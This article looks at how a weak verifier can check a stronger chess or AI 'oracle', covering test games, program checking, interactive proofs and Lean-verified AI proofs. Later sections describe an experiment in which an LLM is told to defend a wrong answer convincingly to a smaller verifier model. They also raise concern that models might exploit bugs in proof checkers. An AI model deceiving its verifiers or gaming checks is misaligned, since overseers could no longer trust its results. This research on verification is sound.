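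In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) denies that human experts and AI systems are the same sort of black box just because they share some opacity. She rejects the argument that both deserve the same kind of blind trust because a layperson cannot follow a specialist's reasoning and nobody can fully follow a neural network's. In the abstract of a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also objects to people presenting AI systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses.

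Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show that an AI system could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They find Boisseau's objections to treating AI as such a source unsuccessful. They suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, would set aside the question of which category AI belongs to. Testifying normally requires an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack, but Bell thinks philosophers can still learn when to rely on them by modelling them as human witnesses.

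An advisee has to check different things depending on whether the advice comes from an instrument or an expert. An instrument such as an endgame table has no interest in who wins, but a human assistant might be bribed, so the player also has to consider the assistant's motives. The oracle in the thought experiment calculates like a table and has goals like a person, which is roughly the overlap between the two that Majszak and Sartori describe.

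## Checking an oracle by playing on

An oracle without goals cannot lie, but it can make mistakes that a beginner cannot spot by looking at its moves. The beginner can instead set up a spare board, follow the oracle's advice for both sides until checkmate, and see who wins.

In *Playing Chess With the Devil*, the computer scientists Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan turned this into a puzzle. Their oracle is a program that plays perfectly except in one position, where the player to move could win but the program picks a losing move. The advisee does not know which position it is and cannot tell who is winning until the game is nearly over. For simplicity, there are no draws. The puzzle is whether the advisee can use this oracle to play perfectly.

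### An oracle with one error

The advisee can check the oracle's advice by playing test games. Before each move, the advisee has the oracle play both sides to the end of the game from every position reachable in one move. If the test game after the recommended move ends in a loss but the test game after some other move ends in a win, the advisee plays that other move. Otherwise, the advisee plays the recommended move.

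The table shows a small game in which the advisee moves, the opponent replies, and the advisee moves again.

| Advisee's first move | Opponent's reply | Results the advisee can then choose between |
|---|---|---|
| A | c | Win or loss |
| A | d | Loss or loss |
| B | e | Win or loss |
| B | f | Win or win |

Suppose move A loses because the opponent will answer d, move B wins, and the oracle's one error is to recommend A. In the test game after A, the oracle finds d for the opponent and the advisee loses. The test game after B ends in a win, so the advisee switches to B.

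Now suppose the oracle correctly recommends B but would choose the losing move after B and e. If the test game after B happens to include e, both test games end in losses, and the advisee stays with B. If the opponent then answers e in the real game, the advisee tests again, sees that the recommended move loses and the other wins, and plays the other.

The proof that this always works uses the fact that an error can only hurt the side that makes it. Suppose the advisee could have won but the rule picked a losing move. There are two ways this could have happened:

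- The advisee kept the recommended move. The recommendation was then the oracle's one error, so the oracle played the test games perfectly. It must have lost the one after the recommended move and won the one after some better move. But in that case the advisee would have switched.
- The advisee switched to a losing move. The test game after that move ended in a win, so the oracle must have erred on the opponent's side. That was its only error, so its recommendation was sound and the test game after it should have been won. But in that case the advisee would not have switched.

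Lipton and Regan consider the possible loophole that both test games might reach the same faulty position. This does not matter, because the error would hurt the same side in both games, so it could not turn a win into a loss in one and a loss into a win in the other. However, the proof assumes that play never returns to an earlier position.

With ℓ legal moves and test games n moves long, the number of moves the oracle has to make for each decision is proportional to nℓ. If there are 30 legal moves and each test game lasts 80 moves, counting each side's moves separately, the oracle has to make 2,400 moves. That is a lot for one decision, but a full search would have to examine roughly 30⁸⁰ continuations.

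Lipton and Regan add that the argument still works with draws, if "win" stands for the true value of the position and "loss" for anything worse. This seems right only if the advisee knows the true value. Suppose the test game after the recommended move ends in a loss, and the test game after a different move ends in a draw. The recommendation may have been an error, and a draw may be the best result available. Or the position may be winning and the oracle may have erred later in the test game, in which case switching moves would give up the win. The advisee can find out by also testing later positions in the lost game for better moves, but this takes many more test games.

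### More errors and more oracles

A test game can fail to expose a bad recommendation if the oracle also makes a mistake when it plays for the opponent. In the small game, suppose the oracle recommends A and then, playing for the opponent, answers with c instead of d. The test game ends in a win, so the advisee plays A against the real opponent and loses to d. This could easily happen with a real engine, since one that recommended A because it overlooked d might overlook d again in the test game.

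A hostile oracle of the kind Miller and colleagues describe would do the same thing on purpose. Test games therefore check only the oracle's competence. They work if the oracle chooses its moves the same way whether or not the game counts.

Lipton and Regan call two errors related if one of the faulty positions can arise from the other through correct play. They think the advisee can cope with two related errors by testing every position along the oracle's expected line of play. The number of moves needed for a single decision then grows with n², and in the example above it rises from 2,400 to about 97,000.

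A second oracle can again reduce the amount of checking needed. Suppose one oracle is perfect and the other makes up to two errors, but the advisee does not know which is which. There are two legal moves, A and B, and each oracle plays a test game after each move.

| Test games | Advisee's choice |
|---|---|
| Both oracles' games after A are wins | A |
| Both oracles' games after A are losses | B |
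| One oracle's games are both wins, the other's both losses | Either move |
| One oracle's game is a win only after A, the other's only after B | Unclear |

The first two rows also apply with A and B swapped. When the oracles agree about a move, they must be right, because one of them is perfect. In the third row, the perfect oracle rates both moves the same, so the choice does not matter. The last row can occur only if the faulty oracle has made two errors, one on each side. Lipton and Regan rule this out for related errors.

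They left several versions open, including unrelated errors, two oracles that both err, and a count that treats all the errors on one line of play as a single error. In *Games With Oracles That Lie*, a talk on later work with Lipton, Regan (2015) states without proof that an advisee can play perfectly with an oracle that makes any fixed number of errors, k. But the time needed grows exponentially with both k and the length of the game, h. An advisee with that much time could probably search the whole game without an oracle. With two oracles that make k errors between them, the time falls to around hᵏ. For a game of 80 moves, that is about 500,000 steps if k is 3, but 10¹⁹ if k is 10. Real engines surely make far more errors than that. An engine that erred on only one position in a billion would still err on 10³⁶ positions across all of chess.

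Regan introduces the problem with an old riddle. A traveller at a fork meets a man who either always lies or always tells the truth. The traveller can ask him, "If I asked you whether the left road is safe, would you say yes?" A liar would lie about his own lie, so "yes" means that the left road is safe whichever kind of man he is. Regan finds that this sort of question no longer works if the truthful man is allowed a single lie, so an adviser who is nearly always right is harder to deal with than one who always lies.

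### Program checking

Computer scientists had studied the general problem since 1989, when Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checking. A checker takes one of a program's answers, runs the program on other inputs without examining its code, and then either accepts the answer or reports a bug. It should nearly always accept a correct program's answers and rarely accept a wrong answer from a faulty one.

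In 1990 Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get right answers out of a program that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a program should multiply numbers by 7 and keep only the last six digits. Call the correct result f(x). For any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r),

where the sums also keep only the last six digits. Instead of asking for f(x), the user picks r at random, asks for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts. Each of these inputs is equally likely to be any six-digit number. If the program errs on 1 per cent of inputs, the result is therefore wrong at most 2 per cent of the time, whatever x is. Taking the majority result of five attempts brings this below 1 in 10,000. Even a hostile programmer who chose which 1 per cent to get wrong could not make the method fail on one particular x.

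The advisee's test games correct an oracle in a similar way, but they rely on a weaker relation, that a position's value depends on the values of the positions one move later. Chess has no obvious equivalent of adding a random number. All the test games start close to the position on the board, so if the oracle is weak in positions of that type, its errors may affect many of the games at once.

### Checking an endgame table

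The same relation makes it possible to check an endgame table without playing any games. A checker compares each entry with the entries for the positions one move later. Suppose the table lists White's wins with the distance to checkmate, counting each side's moves separately. The entries must then satisfy four conditions:

- The distance is 0 only if Black is checkmated.
- If White is to move and wins in n, the quickest win among the next positions takes n − 1.
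- If Black is to move and White wins in n, every black move leads to a win for White, and the slowest takes n − 1.
- If the table lists no win, White has no move to a listed win, or Black has a move that avoids one or is stalemated.

If the table listed only results, it could pass such a check and still be wrong. Suppose White can move from position P to position R, and Black's only move from R leads back to P. The table could list P as won because R is won, and R as won because P is won. Each entry agrees with its neighbour, but White would repeat the same moves forever without giving checkmate. Listing distances would prevent this mistake, because P's distance would have to be one more than R's, and R's one more than P's, which is impossible. If the distance falls by one with every move, the game must eventually reach checkmate.

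Draws do not need distances, because a game that repeats positions forever is a draw. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* (emarzion, 2023) therefore defines wins by building up from finished games, and lets draws refer to one another without end. *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation* (2026) makes the same distinction for a general class of games. Proof of a win or loss includes numbers that fall as play goes on. Proof of a draw combines wins and losses numbered this way with a separate set of unnumbered positions in which either player can keep avoiding a loss.

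Programmers check their tables, though not always thoroughly. Hurd and Haworth note in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* that Eugene Nalimov ran a consistency check on each of his widely used tables. The check caught some faulty ones, but it shared 80 per cent of its code with the program that generated them, so it could have missed a mistake in the shared code. Another program failed to record some positions as already lost. The bug affected seven four-piece tables and 35 five-piece ones, then spread to many six-piece tables before anyone noticed. A check confined to one ending will also miss errors carried over from the simpler endings that follow a capture.

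A correct table can still mislead someone who misreads it. If an engine mistakes the distance to the next capture or pawn move for the distance to checkmate, it may fail to take an undefended piece. At a computer checkers championship, a program lost a game it could have drawn because it misread its tables.

Hurd (2005), in *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, went further than consistency checks and proved that his tables follow from the laws of chess. He translated the laws, without pawns or castling, into formal logic and gave them to a theorem prover, a program that accepts a conclusion only if each step follows from fixed rules of inference. His central definitions follow the usual backward calculation:

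- White has won within 0 moves if Black is checkmated.
- With White to move, White wins within n moves if some move leads to a position, with Black to move, that White wins within n.
- With Black to move, White wins within n + 1 moves if White wins within n, or if Black has a legal move and every such move leads to a position that White wins within n.

The tables cover every pawnless ending with up to four pieces, including the kings. There are about 400 million legal positions with each side to move. The calculation took just over five hours on an ordinary computer of the time and used 83 million steps of inference. For king and rook against king, for example, Hurd proved that if White can win with Black to move, 16 moves are enough, and found a position that needs all 16.

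The theorem prover also exposed a gap in the reasoning that a programmer might have missed. With king, queen and rook against king, the calculation found no new wins after six moves. This did not prove that it had found them all, because Black might capture the queen, and White can then need up to 16 moves to win with the rook. The prover accepted the result only after Hurd extended the calculation to 16 moves and showed that the extra rounds added nothing.

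A reader of these tables still has to trust the theorem prover, the program that handles large sets of positions, and the hardware. The reader also has to agree that the formal definitions describe chess, but there are only about 60 of them, and Hurd set them out beside the official laws for comparison. Reading them is much easier than checking hundreds of millions of positions.

Later work has extended the method more to other games than to larger chess endings. emarzion used a verified program to build a table for a Roman game in which three hunters try to trap a bear, but doubted that the program's approach would work for chess with more than four pieces. *The square achievement game on n × n boards* (2026) uses a verified checker that replays a complete winning strategy, which has an answer to every possible reply. The proof that the checker is sound assumes nothing about where the strategy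 came from, so the advisee could safely follow a strategy that passed the check even if a hostile oracle had supplied it.

Checking an oracle this way is harder when the rules depend on what happened earlier in the game. Some versions of Go forbid any move that recreates an earlier position. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) solves several small boards under this rule, but describes it as an open problem to design proofs that outsiders could check.

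One can also verify the search inside an engine. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2025), in *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms*, studied search methods that store earlier results to avoid repeating work. They counted a result as correct if some explicit set of continuations would justify it. By this standard they proved one practical variant correct and found a counterexample to another. But the quality of a correct search that stops after a fixed number of moves still depends on its estimates of the positions where it stops.

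In full-size chess, a complete strategy would be far too large for the advisee to read or replay, so an oracle would have to convince them some other way.

### Freestyle chess

Lipton and Regan took their idea from freestyle chess, in which players may consult as many engines as they like. Eight freestyle tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) report in *Modeling the Centaur* that teams of people and engines consistently finished first, even though engines alone already outplayed the best humans.

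The people in these teams did not have to be strong players. One man who won three freestyle tournaments had no chess rating. Shoresh and Loewenstein also cite a study that found no relation between people's results with engines and their results without them. According to Lipton and Regan, an analysis of the moves showed that the teams played better than engines alone.

Part of the explanation is that the human could choose between two engines when they disagreed. One reader of *Playing Chess With the Devil* objected that the fair comparison was with a program that combined the same engines automatically. The objection seems right, since the tournament results show that a combination beat its parts, but don't show that the combination needed a human.

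Shoresh and Loewenstein tested only the step of choosing between two moves, with programs in every role. They paired Maia, which imitates human players, with a version of Leela of about the same strength. When the two disagreed, a "manager" picked one of their moves. The table shows the average score against a version of Stockfish.

| Who chose the move | Score |
|---|---|
| Maia, playing alone | 0.40 |
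| A strong engine, looking one move ahead | 0.48 |
| The same engine with deeper search, at its best | 0.50 |
| A network trained on the team's results | 0.54 |
| A program that played both suggestions out | 0.80 |

The strong engine would have scored 0.94 if it had played the games itself. It was a poor manager, probably because it evaluated each move as if it would also play the rest of the game. The trained network did better without seeing the suggested moves, apparently because it had learned where each partner was more reliable. Playing the moves out was by far the best method, as in Lipton and Regan's puzzle, but this manager could simulate exactly how the opponent would reply, which no real player can do.

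When Shoresh and Loewenstein gave Maia a stronger partner, the benefits shrank. The engine and the trained network still improved on the partner alone when the partner was slightly stronger than Maia, but not when it was much stronger. Playing the moves out helped even with a much stronger partner. Maia could therefore still contribute, but only in a few important positions that the other managers could not identify.

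The gap between people and engines has grown enormously since the freestyle tournaments. As early as 2015, Lipton and Regan wrote that teams had clearly been better than engines alone "at least until recently". The best current evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players may use engines freely and think for days about a move. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) describes the world championship final that ended that year. Only one game in 120 had a winner, leaving aside one apparent clerical error and the games of a player who seems to have forfeited.

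The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins resulted from the death of one of the players (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten players shared the title.

These events do not include engines playing without human help, so they cannot show directly that people add nothing. But if careful human choices still improved much on a good engine, the best players should sometimes beat the others, and they almost never do. Any remaining advantage is probably too small to win games from the normal starting position, though it might show up in positions that are harder to defend. In November 2025 a poster in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* described an experimental correspondence tournament with deliberately unbalanced openings, like those used in engine competitions.

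Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, distinguish augmentation from synergy in teams of a person and an engine. The engine augments the person if the team outperforms the person alone, but the team has synergy only if it also outperforms the engine alone. A beginner who copies Stockfish is augmented, because he plays far better than he would alone, but there is no synergy, because he plays no better than Stockfish. They argue that when the engine is much stronger than the person, a person who overrules it has far more chances to spoil its moves than to improve them, though people may still contribute by choosing and configuring engines.

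The advisee in the one-error puzzle avoids this danger by never relying on their own opinion of a move. They overrule the oracle only when the oracle's own test games contradict its recommendation.

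## What a weak verifier can be convinced of

Test games can expose an oracle that makes mistakes, but a hostile oracle can lie in the test games too. A proof doesn't have this weakness because the advisee checks each step, so it doesn't matter who supplied the proof or why.

### Checking and finding

Suppose an oracle says that White can force checkmate in two moves. It can back this up with a short certificate, which gives White's first move and then a mating move for each of Black's replies. If each side always has about 30 legal moves, a patient beginner can check the certificate by confirming that each of the 30 final positions is checkmate. To find the mate alone, the beginner might have to try 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 sequences of moves.

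The certificate needs an answer to everything Black can do at every turn, so it grows quickly with the length of the mate.

| Claim | Lines of play in the certificate | Lines of play in a full search |
|---|---|---|
| Mate in 2 | 30 | 27,000 |
| Mate in 3 | 900 | 24 million |
| Mate in 5 | 810,000 | 20 trillion |
| Mate in 20 | about 10²⁸ | about 4 × 10⁵⁷ |

Checking a forced mate takes much less work than finding one, because the certificate includes only one white move in each position. But the certificate for a mate in 20 is too long for anyone to read, and "White wins from here" often refers to an even longer win.

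Sometimes an argument can replace most of the lines. If a white pawn is running to promote and the black king is too far away to catch it, a player can show this by counting squares. Nobody knows an argument of this kind for the 262-move win with rook and knight. According to lecture notes from MIT, computer scientists do not believe that every long computation has a proof much shorter than the computation.

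### Interactive proofs

In the mid-1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff got around this obstacle by letting the person checking the claim ask questions. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim and a much weaker verifier asks questions about it, some of them chosen at random. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover, however clever or dishonest, can convince the verifier of a false one, except with a small probability.

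Suppose a colour-blind advisee has two pawns that look identical to them, and the oracle claims that one is red and the other green. The advisee hides the pawns, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the oracle can always answer correctly. If they are the same, it can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the advisee can therefore be almost certain that the colours differ, despite being unable to see the difference.

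The method that works for chess-like games is less obvious. It builds on the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990. The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over every combination of zeros and ones. Take

g(x, y) = 2xy + 3x + y + 1.

Its values at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 1, 4, 2 and 7, so the sum is 14. The verifier could easily add four numbers, but with 60 variables it would have to add about 10¹⁸.

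The verifier first asks for the sum over y, with x left as a variable, which is g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 8x + 3. The values of this expression at x = 0 and x = 1 must add up to the claimed total. The verifier then picks a random number for x, say 10, and asks the prover to justify the expression's value at x = 10 in the same way. Next, the verifier picks a random number for y, say 3, which leaves only g(10, 3) to check, and the verifier can calculate that alone. Both sides do their arithmetic with remainders after division by 101, so each random choice is one of 101 numbers.

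The table compares an honest prover with one that claims a total of 15.

| Step | Honest prover | Lying prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 14 | 15 |
| Expression in x | 8x + 3 | 7x + 4 |
| Its values at 0 and 1, added | 3 + 11 = 14 | 4 + 11 = 15 |
| Its value at the random number 10 | 83 | 74 |
| Expression in y | 21y + 31 | 20y + 27 |
| Its values at 0 and 1, added | 31 + 52 = 83 | 27 + 47 = 74 |
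| Its value at the random number 3 | 94 | 87 |
| g(10, 3), as the verifier calculates it | 94 | 94 |

The lying prover passes every check but the last. It cannot send the true expression, 8x + 3, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 14 instead of the total it claimed. It has to send a different expression, and two different straight lines cross at most once, in this case at x = 1. If the verifier had happened to pick 1, the prover could have told the truth from then on and escaped detection. The chance of this is 1 in 101 in each round, or about 2 per cent over both, and a large enough prime in place of 101 makes it negligible. The same reasoning applies to curves, because two low-degree polynomials are either identical or different almost everywhere (Feist, 2023, *SUMCHECK Quickie*).

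With 60 variables, the verifier would go through 60 short rounds and then calculate one value of g. a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* describes this as reducing the sum over all inputs to an evaluation at one random input.

### From polynomials to chess

One can also turn a game into arithmetic. A position has the value 1 if White wins from it and 0 otherwise. If it is White's turn and the possible moves lead to positions with values a and b, White wins if either is 1, so the value is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). If it is Black's turn, White wins only if both are 1, so the value is ab. Working backwards from the end of the game produces one enormous formula for "White wins from here", which a verifier can test at random numbers, much as in the sum-check. The method needs polynomials of low degree, and each multiplication can double the degree, but Adi Shamir found a way to keep it low.

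Shamir's theorem is usually written IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of problems for which an interactive proof can convince a verifier whose work grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Chess on an n-by-n board belongs to PSPACE if the rules limit the game to a polynomial number of moves, such as n³. A program can explore one line of play to its end, then go back a move and try another, so it needs to store only the current line. For an 80-move line, that is about 80 positions, even though the line has some 30⁸⁰ alternatives. Shamir's theorem therefore implies that an oracle could convince a far weaker advisee that White wins such a game, without the advisee having to trust it.

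If chess has no limit on the number of moves, a single prover probably can't convince a weak verifier about every position. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that unlimited chess on an n-by-n board is EXPTIME-complete. This means that a computer can solve it in exponential time, and that every other problem solvable in exponential time translates efficiently into a position in this game. If a single prover could convince a weak verifier about all such positions, it could do the same for all those other problems, and by Shamir's theorem they would all be in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Most complexity theorists think some of them need more memory than that, but nobody has proved it. A verifier who can question two provers separately can in principle go further, even if the provers are competing.

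One prover is enough again if the fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw after a polynomial number of moves without a pawn move or capture. Pawns only move forwards and each capture removes a piece, so a game can contain only a limited number of pawn moves and captures. The whole game therefore has polynomial length.

### What the theorem leaves out

Shamir's theorem describes how the verifier's work grows as the board gets larger. Ordinary chess has only one board size, so the theorem gives no figure for how much work an advisee would have to do.

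The prover may also have to do a vast amount of work. In the small example, even an honest prover had to work out sums at x = 10, although the original sum used only zeros and ones. In the chess version, it would have to evaluate the formula at points that correspond to no chess position. Even an oracle with a complete 32-piece table, which would contain the value of every real position, could not simply look up the answers.

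The claim must also be exact, such as "White can force checkmate within 80 moves." "This move gives you the best practical chances" is exact only if someone first specifies how the opponent makes mistakes, and it is much less clear how anyone could state a plan for the real world so precisely. Soundness protects the advisee only against false claims, so a hostile oracle could prove that one move draws without mentioning another that wins.

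Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* that, for some problems, checking an answer is harder than finding one. In one of their examples, a patient needs a fixed total dose from two treatments in the shortest possible time. If one treatment delivers the drug faster, the patient should receive only that one. If the rates are exactly equal, any division between the two is equally good. Suppose programs supply the two rates digit by digit, without end. To check an answer that splits the time evenly, one has to know whether the rates are exactly equal, and a million matching digits would not settle that. Comparing the answer with another correct one does not help, because a problem can have several correct answers. This obstacle depends on numbers with endless digits, which chess does not have.

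### Verifiers who make mistakes

In the theory, the verifier carries out every check correctly, but people make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what happens when they do. In its model, a person questions a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, about an argument that the person could not have produced.

The claim stays fixed throughout the review. In each round the person asks for some detail, the LLM supplies it and the person checks it. The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, where

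q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Here q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is a lower limit on the chance that the person performs the check correctly. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is how much risk of accepting a false claim they will tolerate. They reject it as soon as a check fails or they run out of rounds. They can also ask for clarification, but the answers add no evidence.

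Suppose δ is 0.05, so the evidence must reach 20, and a correct check exposes a false claim half the time. If the person makes no mistakes, each pass doubles the evidence and five passes are enough. If the person performs only 90 per cent of checks correctly, q̄ is 0.55, each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.8, and the claim needs six passes.

Soundness guarantees that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the LLM does. Passing a check multiplies the evidence for a claim by 1/q̄, and failing one reduces it to zero. A false claim passes each check with probability at most q̄, so the evidence for it does not grow on average. Since the evidence starts at 1, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

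Under the completeness guarantee, if an honest LLM gives an adequate answer with probability at least a in each round, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)ᴷ, where K is the number of checks needed. With a = 0.99, c = 0.9 and six checks, this lower bound is only 0.50. The actual probability may be higher, because the bound assumes that every slip leads to a rejection.

Longer reviews make this problem worse. Suppose a claim must pass 50 independent checks, and a false claim passes each with probability 0.9 and a true one with probability 0.98. The false claim passes all 50 with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 per cent, but the true one does so with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or only 36 per cent. Allowing a few failures makes the true claim more likely to pass, but also the false one.

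| Checks | Failures allowed | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.5% | 36% |
| 50 | 1 | 3.4% | 74% |
| 50 | 2 | 11% | 92% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.8% | 99.7% |

A verifier can have both kinds of protection, but only by running many more checks and tolerating some failures. Tolerance makes sense when a failure may be the verifier's own mistake. But a single real failure refutes the claim, so repeating a failed check is usually better than ignoring it.

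Zhang and colleagues' main example is a conference schedule that an LLM produces and claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, then draws one at random each round and checks the relevant entries against the records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, drawing that pair of sessions exposes the conflict, whatever the LLM says. The organiser can also follow up on anything suspicious, as long as a fixed share of the checks stays random.

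Random checking works badly for the schedule, however. If it has 100 requirements and only one conflict, a random draw misses the conflict 99 times in 100. With c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the organiser would need more than 300 passed checks, while checking the whole list takes only 100. The sum-check works much better because a false claim there is wrong at nearly every point the verifier might choose. By the PCP theorem, one can rewrite any proof to spread errors out in a similar way, so that a verifier who reads a fixed number of randomly chosen letters will catch a false proof with 99 per cent probability, however long it is. But the rewritten proof is even harder to read than the original.

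Several small checks can still catch errors more reliably than one large check. Zhang and colleagues consider a person who must decide whether one table of numbers is the product of two others. They assume that the person would multiply the tables out correctly only 93.8 per cent of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2 per cent chance of accepting a wrong product. A quicker test, devised by Rūsiņš Freivalds, multiplies both sides by a random column of numbers and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. With five such tests the risk falls to 3.3 per cent, and the person still accepts a correct product at least 91 per cent of the time. These figures depend on how tiring each task is assumed to be. If multiplying the tables out were half as tiring as they assume, it would also meet their targets.

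They also ran simulations in which a second LLM played the verifier. The prover answered a multiple-choice question and defended its answer, while the verifier challenged whatever seemed weakest. The table shows how often the verifier accepted an initial answer that the prover never changed. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 hard science questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a harder test covering many fields, and they used 513 of its questions.

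| Test | Prover and verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 3 of 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% |

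On the science questions, the first two verifiers accepted correct answers far more often than wrong ones. On the harder exam, Haiku did slightly worse than random guessing, perhaps because it lacked the knowledge to challenge anything important. In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to deliberately defend a wrong answer, and Haiku accepted it in 6 per cent of runs. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 9 per cent of runs, but the difference could be due to chance.

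The simulations do not test the theorems, because the LLM verifiers did not use prescribed checks or count evidence, and no people took part. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people would carry out such checks, and the earlier evidence that Zhang and colleagues cite is not very encouraging. In a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

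### Proofs that computers check

People can avoid most of these slips by leaving the checking to a computer, as Hurd did with his endgame tables. Mathematicians now mostly use Lean, a program introduced in 2013 that checks proofs written as code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as addressing a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on. AI has made the bottleneck much worse by producing proofs faster than people can read them.

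On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not. Human readers can easily miss a sign error, but Lean would normally reject a proof that contained one.

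It does not follow that every manuscript with Lean code is right. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about such code, particularly if an AI wrote it:

- Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?

People still have to read the statement being proved. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a statement trivially true would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof that didn't establish the intended theorem. Someone would have to check about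 5,600 lines of definitions to know that an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, proves the right thing. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have been misled.

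Compiling the code can be difficult too. When Anthropic, another AI company, produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores, which compiled it. The verifier had to borrow equipment from the prover, which would be unwise if the prover were a hostile oracle.

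The Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code, which is designed to trick the user or exploit bugs. For both, it recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the statement in a trusted environment, and comparator then builds the proof in isolation and checks whether it proves exactly that statement.

The largest test so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof, which he produced with the company's model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there is no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

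The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took months to produce and about a day to check. The statement was easy to check because experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written checker accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), Mathlib's maintainers certified that the proof was correct.

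They used several checkers because any one of them might have a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, so people wondered whether a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen a model do this without being asked, but he wrote a new checker that comes with a formal proof of its own. It was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

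A checked proof may also have little to do with the explanation that comes with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis and two colleagues showing that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not match the company's written proof. The theorem can be right even if the argument people read is wrong. An oracle could likewise prove that a move wins but give a false account of why, and a player who learned from that account would play worse.

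Alpöge's proof avoids the problem by offering no explanation. Scott Aaronson, whom Torres quotes, expects extracting its ideas to take years. In the meantime, mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis as a step in other proofs without understanding why it is true. A chess player with a proven winning move is worse off, because the player needs another one after the opponent replies.

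## Experiments with lying chess advisers

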